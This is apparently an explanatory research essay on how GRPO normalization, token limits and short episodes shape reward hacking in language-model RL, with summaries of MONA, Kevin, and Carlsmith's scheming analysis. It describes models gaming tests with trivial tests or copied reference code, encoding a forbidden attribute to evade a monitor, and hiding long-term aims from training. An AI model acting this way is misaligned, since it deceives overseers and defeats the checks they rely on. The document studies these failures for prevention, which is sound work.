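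The table compares the pushes per token in the example before any clipping, taking the honest solution's push as 1 under each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Hack | Wrong answer | Truncated | Total weight of failures relative to successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO, GSPO | 8 | −0.53 | −0.27 | 1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO, *DAPO*, LUSPO | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.85 |
| Balanced Aggregation | 1 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 1.00 |

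A paper that reports using GRPO may have used the version in either of the first two rows. Huang and colleagues note that the open-source training system veRL averages over tokens by default, while the original GRPO formula divides by response length. Code can also differ from the published formula. The PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Readers therefore have to check the code or configuration to find out whether a published hacking result includes the eightfold boost.

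Huang and colleagues also compared the averaging rules by training two models on mathematics for 500 steps with groups of sixteen. Token averaging generally worked better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while dividing by length, which gives each response equal weight, generally worked better for Qwen3-1.7B. They attribute the difference to response lengths. The 7B model's lengths varied more, which makes equal weighting more harmful. The 1.7B model had a wider gap in length between right and wrong answers, which makes token averaging more harmful. Their balanced rule was competitive for both models and usually lost less accuracy late in training.

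The token limit may have contributed to this reversal. The 7B model trained under a limit of 2,048 tokens and the 1.7B model under 8,192. A tighter limit leaves less room for wrong answers to run longer than right ones, and token averaging performs badly because of that difference in length. Because the experiment changed both the model and the limit, it can't separate their effects.

### When the honest solution no longer fits

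Suppose that the honest solution needs 2,400 tokens instead of 1,600, and nothing else changes. The software stops it at 2,000 tokens, so it receives a reward of 0. The hack is unchanged but is now the only success in the group, so its advantage rises from 1.73 to √7, or 2.65. Its push per token rises from 8.66 to 13.2 on the scale used above. The honest solution's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38.

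The effect of masking on the numbers depends on when the software applies it. The table gives the hack's advantage when the honest solution fits within the limit and when it does not.

| Treatment of truncated rollouts | GRPO, fits | GRPO, cut off | Dr. GRPO, fits | Dr. GRPO, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as 0 | 1.73 | 2.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Masked after computing advantages | 1.73 | 2.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
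| Masked before computing advantages | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Masking after the calculation leaves the hack's advantage at 2.65 and only removes the honest solution's penalty. Masking before it compares the hack with only the two wrong answers, which gives it an advantage of 1.41. Under the same mask, the hack would get 1.00 if the honest solution fitted, so the limit still raises its advantage by 41%, compared with 53% (from 1.73 to 2.65) without a mask. This mask also let truncation increase at Skywork.

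Dr. GRPO reduces the increase to 17% without masking, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every rollout fails or nearly every rollout succeeds, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias. In a group of sixteen, it multiplies the update by about 4.1 when one rollout succeeds, compared with 2 when half do. A low limit turns honest successes into zeros, so more prompts end up with few successes, and a lone success gets the most weight. The effect is stronger in larger groups, since a single hack gets an advantage of 2.65 among eight rollouts and 3.87 among sixteen.

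Dr. GRPO has the drawback of making the penalty on the truncated honest solution ten times as large relative to the hack. Under the original GRPO, the penalty per token is a seventieth of the push per token toward the hack, and under Dr. GRPO it is a seventh. Dr. GRPO follows the reward more accurately, but changing the divisor can't correct the reward itself, which is wrong because the limit gives a sound solution zero.

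The hack also changes how training treats the other rollouts in its group. Without it, all eight would fail and the group would contribute nothing to the update. One success gives the other seven a negative advantage. So on a problem whose honest solutions do not fit within the limit, the first hack leads training to reinforce only that rollout and penalize every honest attempt in its group.

The same formula then determines how the hack spreads. As later groups contain more hacks, each hack's advantage falls, from 2.65 when one rollout in eight hacks to 1.73 for two and 1.00 for four. Their combined advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.46 to 4.00, and falls only when more than half the group is hacking. Once all eight rollouts hack, every advantage is zero and training on that prompt stops.

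Raising the limit at that point would not reverse what the model has learned. An honest solution that now fits gets a reward of 1, but so do the seven hacks in its group, so every advantage is still zero. Skywork's model recovered from its learned brevity because longer answers earned more reward once the limit rose, but a model that already gets full reward by hacking gets no more for an honest solution. If anything, the honest attempts that still fail will reinforce the hack.

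### Hacked kernels in *Kevin*

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) ran into a closely related problem in *Kevin*, where they trained models to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU. For each task, the model received a working reference version in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and had to write a faster version in the lower-level language CUDA. A correct kernel scored 0.3 points plus its speedup (the reference's running time divided by the kernel's), and an incorrect kernel scored zero.

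In early experiments, smaller models such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the reward. They copied the reference into their answer, inherited its method, or wrapped it in a statement that catches errors, so the answer was correct because it used the reference. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write correct kernels, the hacked ones are "likely the only ones receiving positive reward", and advantage normalization then reinforces them disproportionately.

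Their scoring rule shows how strong this effect can be. A hack that copies the reference would run at about the reference's speed and score about 1.3. In a group of sixteen where the other fifteen score zero, its advantage is 3.87. The advantage would be the same if the copy had scored 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of a lone nonzero reward. If one of the other fifteen were a correct, honest kernel that ran at half the reference's speed and scored 0.8, the hack's advantage would fall to 3.26 and the honest kernel's would be 1.87, so training would reinforce the honest kernel too.

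Baronio and colleagues attribute the hacking to the model's weakness, and they switched to the stronger QwQ-32B to fix it. They don't attribute it to truncation or to division by length. But GRPO uses only the rewards, so a solution that ran out of tokens counts exactly the same as one the model could not write. A capable model is therefore in the same position as the 7B model if the limit is too low for its honest solutions. This was probably less of a problem in the final runs, which allowed about 16,000 tokens per response and later about 22,000.

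The stronger model still hacked some tasks. When asked to merge several operations into one kernel, it merged the easy ones and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded with stricter checks that gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators. They also switched to a constant length divisor because long training made the model produce repetitive nonsense. The constant divisor, together with a tight cap on gradient size, delayed this until step 100. They do not report whether the new divisor affected hacking.

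### How strong the bias is in practice

The formula shows the direction of the bias, but researchers dispute its size in practice. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew in both runs while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, and wrong answers on test problems were much longer than under Dr. GRPO. These results fit the theory well, but Dr. GRPO removes the division by standard deviation as well as the division by length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

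Fatemi and colleagues accept the conclusion but reject part of the explanation. They argue that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so the divisor alone doesn't explain why wrong answers get longer. They instead attribute the effect to the special token that ends a response. When a response has a negative advantage, the update makes the model less likely to produce that token at that point. A positive advantage has the opposite effect. This mechanism would lengthen wrong answers even if the divisor were constant.

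Length bias also works differently near the limit. The software cuts off a truncated response before it produces an end token, so penalizing that response can't discourage the model from stopping. In the worked example, only the two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens push the model to write longer responses. At a high truncation rate, few failures contain an end token, so this source of length growth should weaken.

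Fatemi and colleagues also used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew longer, which they present as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives length. But their loss is averaged over the response, and their own analysis shows that this average shrinks with length when the reward is negative, so the loss would fall whatever made the responses longer. Under GRPO, these identical rewards would have contributed no gradient.

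In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth in response length to GRPO both giving every token equal credit and scaling that credit by length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the CountDown arithmetic game with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Under GRPO, right answers got slightly longer, while wrong answers first got shorter and then substantially longer. A simpler method that trained on both right and wrong answers showed similar growth. When they trained only on right answers, lengths stayed about the same.

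This is good evidence that training on wrong answers causes the growth. A shift toward harder problems among the answers still wrong late in training is an unlikely explanation, because the number of wrong answers also fell in the run that used only right answers, and lengths did not rise there. The experiment does not show that division by length is responsible, because Samineni and colleagues never trained without it, and Fatemi's end-token mechanism predicts the same pattern.

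Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, although they were asking a different question. They trained models on only the successful rollouts or only the failed ones, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, then repeated the comparison with the length bias removed. Accuracy followed the same broad pattern. They did not report how response lengths changed, but they tested each model at both 32,768 and 8,192 tokens, and the accuracy lost at the shorter length roughly indicates how much a model depends on long answers.

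With standard GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on failures lost 5.26 points on AIME 2024 at the shorter length, and the one trained on successes lost 3.75. Without the length bias, they lost 4.90 and 3.70. The gap between the two models shrank from 1.51 points to 1.20, and from 2.35 to 1.68 on a second competition benchmark. Removing the bias therefore closed between a fifth and a third of the gap, though even that may be noise, since AIME has only 30 problems. Most of the gap seems to come from training on failures rather than from the length bias.

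Liu, Yin and colleagues also consider the bias minor in GRPO. They reason that successes and failures contribute about equally to each update, so the pressure to shorten right answers largely offsets the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. In GSPO, clipping upsets this balance because it removes whole responses and, with the usual settings, removes more failures than successes. This leaves a net pressure toward shorter responses.

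Their experiments support the point about GSPO. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and otherwise identical settings, a vision-language model's responses grew longer under GRPO but collapsed in length under GSPO. The collapse disappeared when they added harder mathematics problems to the training set. In text-only training, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 2,611 tokens with GSPO and 3,940 with LUSPO, while a 30-billion-parameter model's averaged 6,757 with GSPO and 11,014 with LUSPO. Both models also scored higher on AIME 2024 with LUSPO.

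Accuracy results for GRPO are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues compared division by length with token averaging at a limit of 2,048 tokens, using models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Average scores over eight mathematics benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points, and neither method was consistently better.

This evidence makes it unlikely that division by length does much harm in ordinary mathematics training, but it is less informative about hacking. Liu, Yin and colleagues describe a balance between successes and failures. A hack and an honest solution both count as successes, and nothing offsets the preference for the shorter success. Two honest solutions to the same mathematics problem are also unlikely to differ in length as much as a two-line override and a working program. The bias grows in proportion to the difference in length, so it could be negligible in these experiments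 and still matter in a coding environment with a loophole.

None of these studies varied the token limit and the averaging rule together while measuring how often the model hacked, so the only evidence here for the size of their combined effect on hacking is the arithmetic and the account in *Kevin*. The arithmetic suggests that the limit matters more than the divisor once honest solutions no longer fit, because a constant divisor can remove the hack's eightfold boost, but the hack is still the only rollout that gets any reward.

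## Why short episodes leave out multi-step reward hacks

A tight limit favors the test override, which is short, over a multi-step hack, such as probing a hidden test with odd answers and then writing a program to match. A low-budget run can leave out the multi-step hack for three reasons.

A model can't carry out a hack that takes several submissions if the episode ends after one response. If the episode allows ten, the model may still never try the whole sequence, which leaves the optimizer no hack to reinforce. Even if the model does try it, the researcher may score each submission as a separate episode. The odd answers that set up the hack then get zero reward, and the reward they later make possible doesn't make them more likely.

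These problems have different remedies. A higher turn limit allows a hack that was too long for the episode, though it doesn't necessarily make the hack likely. Extra rollouts give a hack that hasn't been sampled more chances to occur, but they don't help if its early steps get no credit when it appears.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and neither is sufficient alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on, so the model's response in a single-turn run is one step, however long it is. Raising the token limit of such a run from 1,536 to 32,768 allows more elaborate one-step hacks but not multi-step ones.

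### How often a rare hack turns up

Before training, the model in Aria Wong's environment hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses, according to *Steering RL Training* (2025), the write-up of that project. At a constant rate, the 51,200 rollouts in one run would contain

51,200 × 0.0009 ≈ 46

instances, or about one every four updates. That gives the optimizer plenty to work with.

Suppose a hack needs two steps, and each has an independent 0.09% chance of appearing in a rollout. The chance of both appearing in the same rollout is 0.0009², or about 0.8 in a million, so the expected number of rollouts with both steps in the run is 0.04.

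| Independent steps needed | Chance per rollout | Expected number in 51,200 rollouts | Rollouts needed to expect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 46 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 0.00000081 | 0.04 | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 0.00000000073 | 0.00004 | 1.4 billion |

A run would have about a 4% chance of containing a complete two-step hack, so a researcher would need 24 such runs to expect one. They would need about 27,000 runs to expect a complete three-step hack.

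Even if a multi-step hack succeeds once during training, a single update may not make it common enough to appear again soon. In Wong's runs, hacks took 80 to 100 training steps to outnumber correct answers. At the initial rate, those steps would have contained 18 to 23 hacks or attempts, and the real number must have been higher because the rate was rising.

Assuming the two steps are independent gives a low estimate of the number of complete hacks, because a model that takes the first step may well be more likely to take the second. If 10% of first steps were followed by the second, the run would contain between four and five complete hacks on average, instead of 0.04. The assumption is most accurate when the first step looks unrelated to the payoff, as when it creates a file that only becomes useful ten actions later.

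Episode length also affects discovery when the hack already fits within the limit. Suppose that each step has a 0.09% chance on every turn, and that the first can come at any point before the second. An episode of *T* turns then offers *T*(*T* − 1)/2 ways to place the two steps, which is 1 for two turns and 190 for twenty. A budget of 102,400 turns pays for 51,200 two-turn episodes, with 0.04 expected hacks, or for 5,120 twenty-turn episodes, with 0.79. The longer episodes find the hack 19 times as often for the same number of turns, provided that the effect of the first step lasts. (They cost more per turn, because the history grows.)

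Partial reward can change these numbers even more. If the first step earns some reward on its own, training can make it common before the second has ever appeared. Suppose that half of all rollouts contain the first step by the middle of the run. The remaining 25,600 rollouts would contain about 12 complete hacks. Finding the two rare steps one after the other takes roughly 2,200 rollouts, plus the time training needs to make the first step common, compared with 1.2 million rollouts to find both at once.

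The first step can also lower the reward. An odd answer uses up a submission, so rollouts that contain one without the follow-up tend to score lower than others in their group. Training then makes the first step rarer, so 0.04 becomes an overestimate.

The policy can also change for reasons unrelated to the hack. A model that learns to inspect files because this helps it solve problems honestly will also read the grading program more often. If both steps of the hack become ten times as common, the expected number of two-step hacks rises a hundredfold, to about four. Training can also narrow what the model tries. If that makes both steps rarer, the expected number falls by the product of the two reductions.

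The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* (2026) reports that in small experiments, the hacks that emerged under reinforcement learning were often lazy and obvious. Cleverer hacks almost never appeared in the rollouts, so training had little chance to strengthen them.

Researchers can try to estimate the rate of a hack that is too rare to count. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* uses importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the event is common and weights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, had the copy write reasoning, and gave that reasoning to the original model as the start of its response. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Estimates for a chain of exploits are unlikely to be more accurate than these estimates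 for single exploits.

### How MONA withholds credit

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed a training method that deliberately leaves the early steps of long hacks uncredited. It is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step *i* to maximize the expected value of

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the episode, where *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i* and γ is a discount of at most 1. An action that earns nothing now can still score well if it raises later rewards. MONA drops every later term and maximizes

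*r*ᴵᵢ + *r*ᴬᵢ

where *r*ᴵᵢ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬᵢ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, and can spend as long as necessary on the estimate. But the estimate must not depend on what the action turns out to cause.

An agent trained only on immediate reward would often have no reason to do useful groundwork. An overseer's approval gives it a reason, but only for groundwork whose value the overseer can see.

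The change to the software is small. After the agent completes a full episode, the software splits the recorded trajectory into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. The second action still starts from the situation the first one created, but the update no longer credits the first action with the second action's reward.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that under MONA, an action can raise the objective only through the state it directly produces, the reward for that step and the overseer's approval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it can also do so by influencing any later state or reward. An agent trained with MONA can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer, but it gains nothing from setting up a later reward.

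### Three test environments

In the first environment, Test-driven Development, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model receives a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program. A second model grades the tests for correctness and validity but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program earns a reward equal to the share of the model's own tests it passes, minus a penalty for long code. The hack is to write correct but trivial tests and then a program that passes only those tests.

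The grade for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. In an invented example, trivial tests earn a grade of 0.9 and the program passes all of them, while thorough tests earn 1.0 and the program passes 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces writing trivial tests, because their total reward is 1.09 (0.09 + 1.00), against 0.70 (0.10 + 0.60) for thorough tests. Under MONA, only the grade counts at the first step, so thorough tests earn more there, 0.10 against 0.09.

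The two methods used the same rewards and ten random seeds each. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, reliable tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both agents tried the hack during training, so MONA's success did not depend on its agent never trying it.

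This hack was also far easier to find than the two-step hack in the calculation above. The model's tests were already somewhat narrow before training, and slightly narrower tests are slightly easier to pass, so the agent could approach the hack gradually and earn more reward along the way.

In a 2025 podcast interview with the MONA researcher David Lindner, Daniel Filan pointed out that if the grader in this example looked only at correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would not favor either. Lindner agreed that the outcome would then depend on what the model already tended to write. He thinks the grader also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness and validity. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore needs an overseer who rates the first step of a hack at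 least slightly below the honest alternative, even if the overseer can't see where that step leads.

The Loan Applications environment tests whether an agent will hide information from a monitor. The model summarizes a loan application, and a monitor penalizes any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone, with a reward of +1 if its decision matches the label and −1 otherwise. By construction, nationality predicts the label perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore get an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

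The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that maximum, while the MONA agent roughly reached it. Both agents almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent appears to have encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

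This hack developed in stages. Early in training, a separate, unmodified model that read the ordinary agent's summaries did nearly as well as the agent itself, so the slanted tone was enough to sway a reader. Later the agent did better than the other model, which suggests it had learned to write summaries that it could decode more easily. The one-step version earned reward first, and training could then develop it into the coordinated version. Stopping the run early would have produced only the one-step version.

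Camera Dropbox is a 4×4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box enter the hole, so the intended solution uses one box. The hack is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Episodes can last 50 moves, far more than in the two language tasks. The approval came from the value function of an agent that already behaved as intended, so the overseer was almost ideal.

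Here the researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count toward an action. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not learn the hack. Longer horizons made the hack more common but also helped the agent complete the task when the approval was noisy, so in some settings an intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, up to three, hacking first appeared at a longer horizon. A researcher would rarely know in advance how many steps the easiest hack needs.

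In another experiment, the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as MONA needed to learn the task from scratch. Since the agent had already discovered the hack, the change must come from what the training rewards.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer can reintroduce the hack through the approval. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval for each summary from the reward that a frozen copy of the model received when it used that summary to make the decision. The agent quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would respond to nationality. The training was still myopic, but the approval for the first step now depended on the later reward.

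Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways an overseer can determine approval. The most cautious overseer imagines finishing the task without the agent and approves actions that would help. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The least restrictive runs the task to completion in the real environment and passes the final reward back, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. More powerful prediction can also let hacks through. If the overseer in the loan task relied on a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

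Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, set out to test several points on this spectrum. The headline figures confirm the original contrast. Ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked it in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from result files the original team released, so they are a check of the published data, not an independent retraining.

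The new experiments replaced the near-ideal approval with a learned one. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best run showed no hacking, but it achieved the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time.

That result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had a single random seed. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The classifiers may have steered the agent away from the hack, or they may have been too weak to teach it any strategy. Longer training could produce a competent honest agent or bring the hack back. Low-budget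 runs in general have this problem, since finding no hacks means much less when the model also rarely succeeds.

### Short credit and short episodes

MONA and a low-budget run can both produce a model that shows no long reward hacks. MONA lets the agent act through the whole task but limits how far back rewards are credited to earlier actions, whereas a low-budget run shortens the task itself and usually gives full credit across the turns that remain. If a run allows five turns, GRPO can reinforce every turn of a five-turn hack.

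| | Long run with ordinary training | MONA | Cheap run with short episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts through the whole task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later rewards give credit to earlier actions | Yes | No | Yes, up to the limit |
| Source of foresight | Later rewards | Overseer's approval | Later rewards, up to the limit |
| A hack longer than the limit can appear | No limit applies | No limit applies | No |
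| Training can reinforce the hack's early steps | Yes | Only if they earn reward or approval themselves | No |

If a MONA agent has had many chances to carry out a long hack and still doesn't, the method has probably worked. The same behavior in a short run isn't evidence that the agent would avoid the hack, because the run ended too early for it to try. The agent can start hacking once someone raises the episode limit and continues ordinary training, since nothing in the short run taught it to avoid the longer hack.

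Lindner told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, as developers typically use it for chatbots, is "kind of MONA already", because it optimizes a single response, scored by a model of human judgment. For an agent that works for a day, he suggested letting it act for perhaps an hour and then judging whether its approach is good. Each hour is in effect a short episode, but the overseer judges the prospects for the whole task, whereas in a low-budget run like Wong's, the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests at the end of the response.

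Neither MONA nor a short episode prevents one-step hacks. In Test-driven Development, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing code length. Wong's override is also a one-step hack, and MONA would leave the incentive for it intact unless the overseer disapproved of it. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the model can't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that nobody could undo. That length depends on the model's abilities, so a step that is safe for a small model may be too long for a stronger one.

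### Aims that reach beyond the episode

A model may also have aims that reinforcement learning did not reinforce. Language models learn from text written by people who plan ahead, and a model can imitate that planning without ever being rewarded for it. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that an agent might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its future self to a long plan, even though training gave it no incentive to do so.

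Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. It distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit the researcher chose, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions, and it can be longer than the researcher assumes.

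Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a game in which an agent can take 1 point today or give 10 points to the agent that plays tomorrow. If each day is a separate episode, a short-sighted agent should take the point. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents trained with simple policy gradients took it. But some agents trained with Q-learning, another standard algorithm, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later episodes. GRPO is a policy-gradient method and compares rollouts from the same prompt, so agents trained with it would probably take the point too. Carlsmith is unsure about the details and recommends checking by experiment.

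Training that applies no pressure beyond the episode may still produce an aim that extends past it. Suppose a model earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to maximize the coins it collects in those ten minutes or over all time. Both aims lead to the same behavior and reward unless the model gets a chance to give up coins now for more later. Carlsmith suggests that the unlimited aim may be more natural, because a time limit is an extra condition the model would have to learn.

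A developer could also use short episodes to give a model long-term goals on purpose. In Carlsmith's example, a company wants a model to maximize profit over a year. Waiting a year for each reward is impractical, so the company rewards actions that look likely to raise the year's profit. MONA's approval works the same way. The agent gets no credit for actual later outcomes, but the approval could still teach it to care about them. Carlsmith thinks models trained this way remain at some risk of scheming.

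Training does not directly reinforce aims that extend beyond the episode, because no update can depend on consequences that occur after the reward arrives. It also penalizes such aims when they reduce reward within the episode. If a model has five minutes to solve a math problem and instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within a century, it fails, and the update makes that choice less likely. Researchers can apply this pressure deliberately by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later and penalizing it when it accepts. Carlsmith lists training on shorter tasks among the fairly simple measures that might reduce the risk of scheming. He also suspects that long episodes make aims beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because they train a model to think about distant consequences, though he calls part of this intuition hazy.

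The reply is weaker for aims that don't reduce reward during training and so are never penalized. It may also fail once a model understands how its training works. A model that wants coins over all time could then refuse the tempting trade because accepting it would lead the researchers to change its aim. It would earn full reward, and training would reinforce its behavior without removing the aim behind it.

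Low-budget runs on small models provide limited evidence about stronger systems. A much more capable model could train on the same short episodes, earn the same rewards, and still pursue a longer-term aim when given a task long enough to allow it. A model with 4 billion parameters probably understands too little about its own training to do this, so penalties on long-term aims should work on it about as well as they ever will.

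## How turn and context limits change what agents learn

Longer episodes allow enough turns for a multi-step hack, but they also make it harder to determine which actions earned the reward. Agents therefore learn different habits under different limits, and training can fail outright if the limit is too high for the model and the task.

### How each limit interrupts the loop

An agent in training repeatedly takes an action and reads the result, called an observation, such as the text of a web page. The episode continues until the agent ends it, usually by submitting an answer, or reaches a limit. The optimizer usually applies the episode's one score to every action in it.

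An episode that reaches the turn limit normally earns zero reward, as a truncated response does, even if its actions were sensible. Some algorithms train only on successes, so they discard those actions instead of penalizing them. Either way, the agent learns only from tasks it can finish within the limit.

The context window can end an episode too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips with a 30,000-token limit on the whole history. The example episodes they used to prepare the models averaged 10,300 tokens and 9.2 tool calls, or about 1,100 tokens per call. At that rate, the history fills the window after about 27 calls, even if the turn limit allows more. They kept overlong episodes in the group average but left them out of the loss. In Skywork's mathematics runs, the same treatment preserved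 part of the pressure to finish.

Other systems drop or shorten old observations so the episode can continue. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains web agents that see only their three most recent observations, along with a list of all their past actions. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trains an agent to find its way between the screens of a simulated mobile app. The agent sees the current screenshot and a line of text for each earlier step, such as a note that it clicked the home icon on page 221. A screenshot takes 729 tokens, so keeping only the current one leaves the context under 1,000 tokens. Twelve screenshots would take about 8,700.

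Dropping an observation can remove the evidence for a later action. For example, an agent might read on its second turn that a store accepts returns for 14 days, and need that number on its ninth. If its context keeps only the last three observations, the page is gone by the fifth turn. The agent can open the page again, which uses up turns, or rely on a note if it wrote one in text that the software keeps. Otherwise it has to guess. If it guesses correctly, the optimizer reinforces the guess even though nothing in the context supports it. Because the page is no longer in its input, the model can't learn from this example to use the number on the page, and at best learns which number is usually right.

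The same loss can prevent an agent from completing a multi-step hack. An agent that reads the grading program on its second turn would no longer have the text in context when it writes its answer on the ninth, even though the turn limit allows the whole sequence.

### Short and long limits compared

Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 750 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a content management system. The algorithm trained the model to imitate only its own successful episodes. Most WebArena tasks take about six steps. They set the training turn limit to 5, 10 or 20 and tested on 62 other tasks with a limit of 30.

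With a limit of 5 turns, the agent improved quickly and then got worse with further training. In tests, it often stopped too early even though it had many more turns available. With a limit of 20, it learned much more slowly. At first it associated going back and clicking random links with success, and it needed several rounds of training to recover. The longer limit gave better results on the content management system, where tasks require exploration, but made little difference on the forum.

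The experiment doesn't separate two possible causes of the decline at 5 turns. The agent saw only short solutions, and it also had less data to learn from because fewer episodes succeeded and each contained fewer actions. Shen and colleagues consider this shortage of data the core problem with short limits.

The slow start at 20 turns follows from giving one reward to the whole episode. If an agent takes 20 turns to finish a task that needed six, imitating the episode reinforces the 14 unnecessary actions as strongly as the six useful ones. GRPO can correct some of this because the same unnecessary actions also appear in failed episodes, where they get a negative advantage, but an algorithm that discards failures can't make this correction.

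Even with failures included, longer episodes produce noisier updates. Suppose only one action affects the outcome. The update still contains a term for every action, each multiplied by the same advantage. The terms for the other actions average out to zero over many episodes, but in any one batch they add noise whose variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. Learning about the decisive action with the same precision therefore takes about four times as many 20-turn episodes as 5-turn ones, or 16 times as many turns. Real tasks have more than one important action, but the example suggests why a small budget favors short episodes.

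Long limits can damage a model as well as slow it down. Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more training tasks. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one with GRPO on AppWorld, where agents work through the programming interfaces of simulated everyday apps, and BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. The table gives success rates in percent, with the training turn limit in brackets. The last column shows results when each team's own method adjusted the limit during training.

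| Benchmark and model | Before RL | Short fixed limit | Long fixed limit | Adjusted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Gemma 3 12B | 55.8 | 59.1 (10) | 45.2 (30) | 64.8 |
| WebArena, Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 | 23.8 (10) | 19.0 (30) | 26.1 |
| AppWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1 | 21.5 (15) | 31.1 (50) | 39.5 |
| AppWorld, Qwen2.5-14B | 18.0 | 56.6 (15) | 65.8 (50) | 77.9 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 66.9 (15) | 60.4 (50) | 71.6 |
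| BFCL, Qwen2.5-14B | 41.6 | 68.8 (15) | 64.1 (50) | 73.6 |

On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, training with a limit of 30 turns left the model about ten points worse than no training. Its episodes grew much longer early in training as it began to explore aimlessly. With a limit of 10, the agent used fewer and fewer turns as training went on. On AppWorld, the longer limit was clearly better, probably because many tasks require coordinating several apps and don't fit in 15 turns. On BFCL, the longer limit was worse, and the 7B run became unstable.

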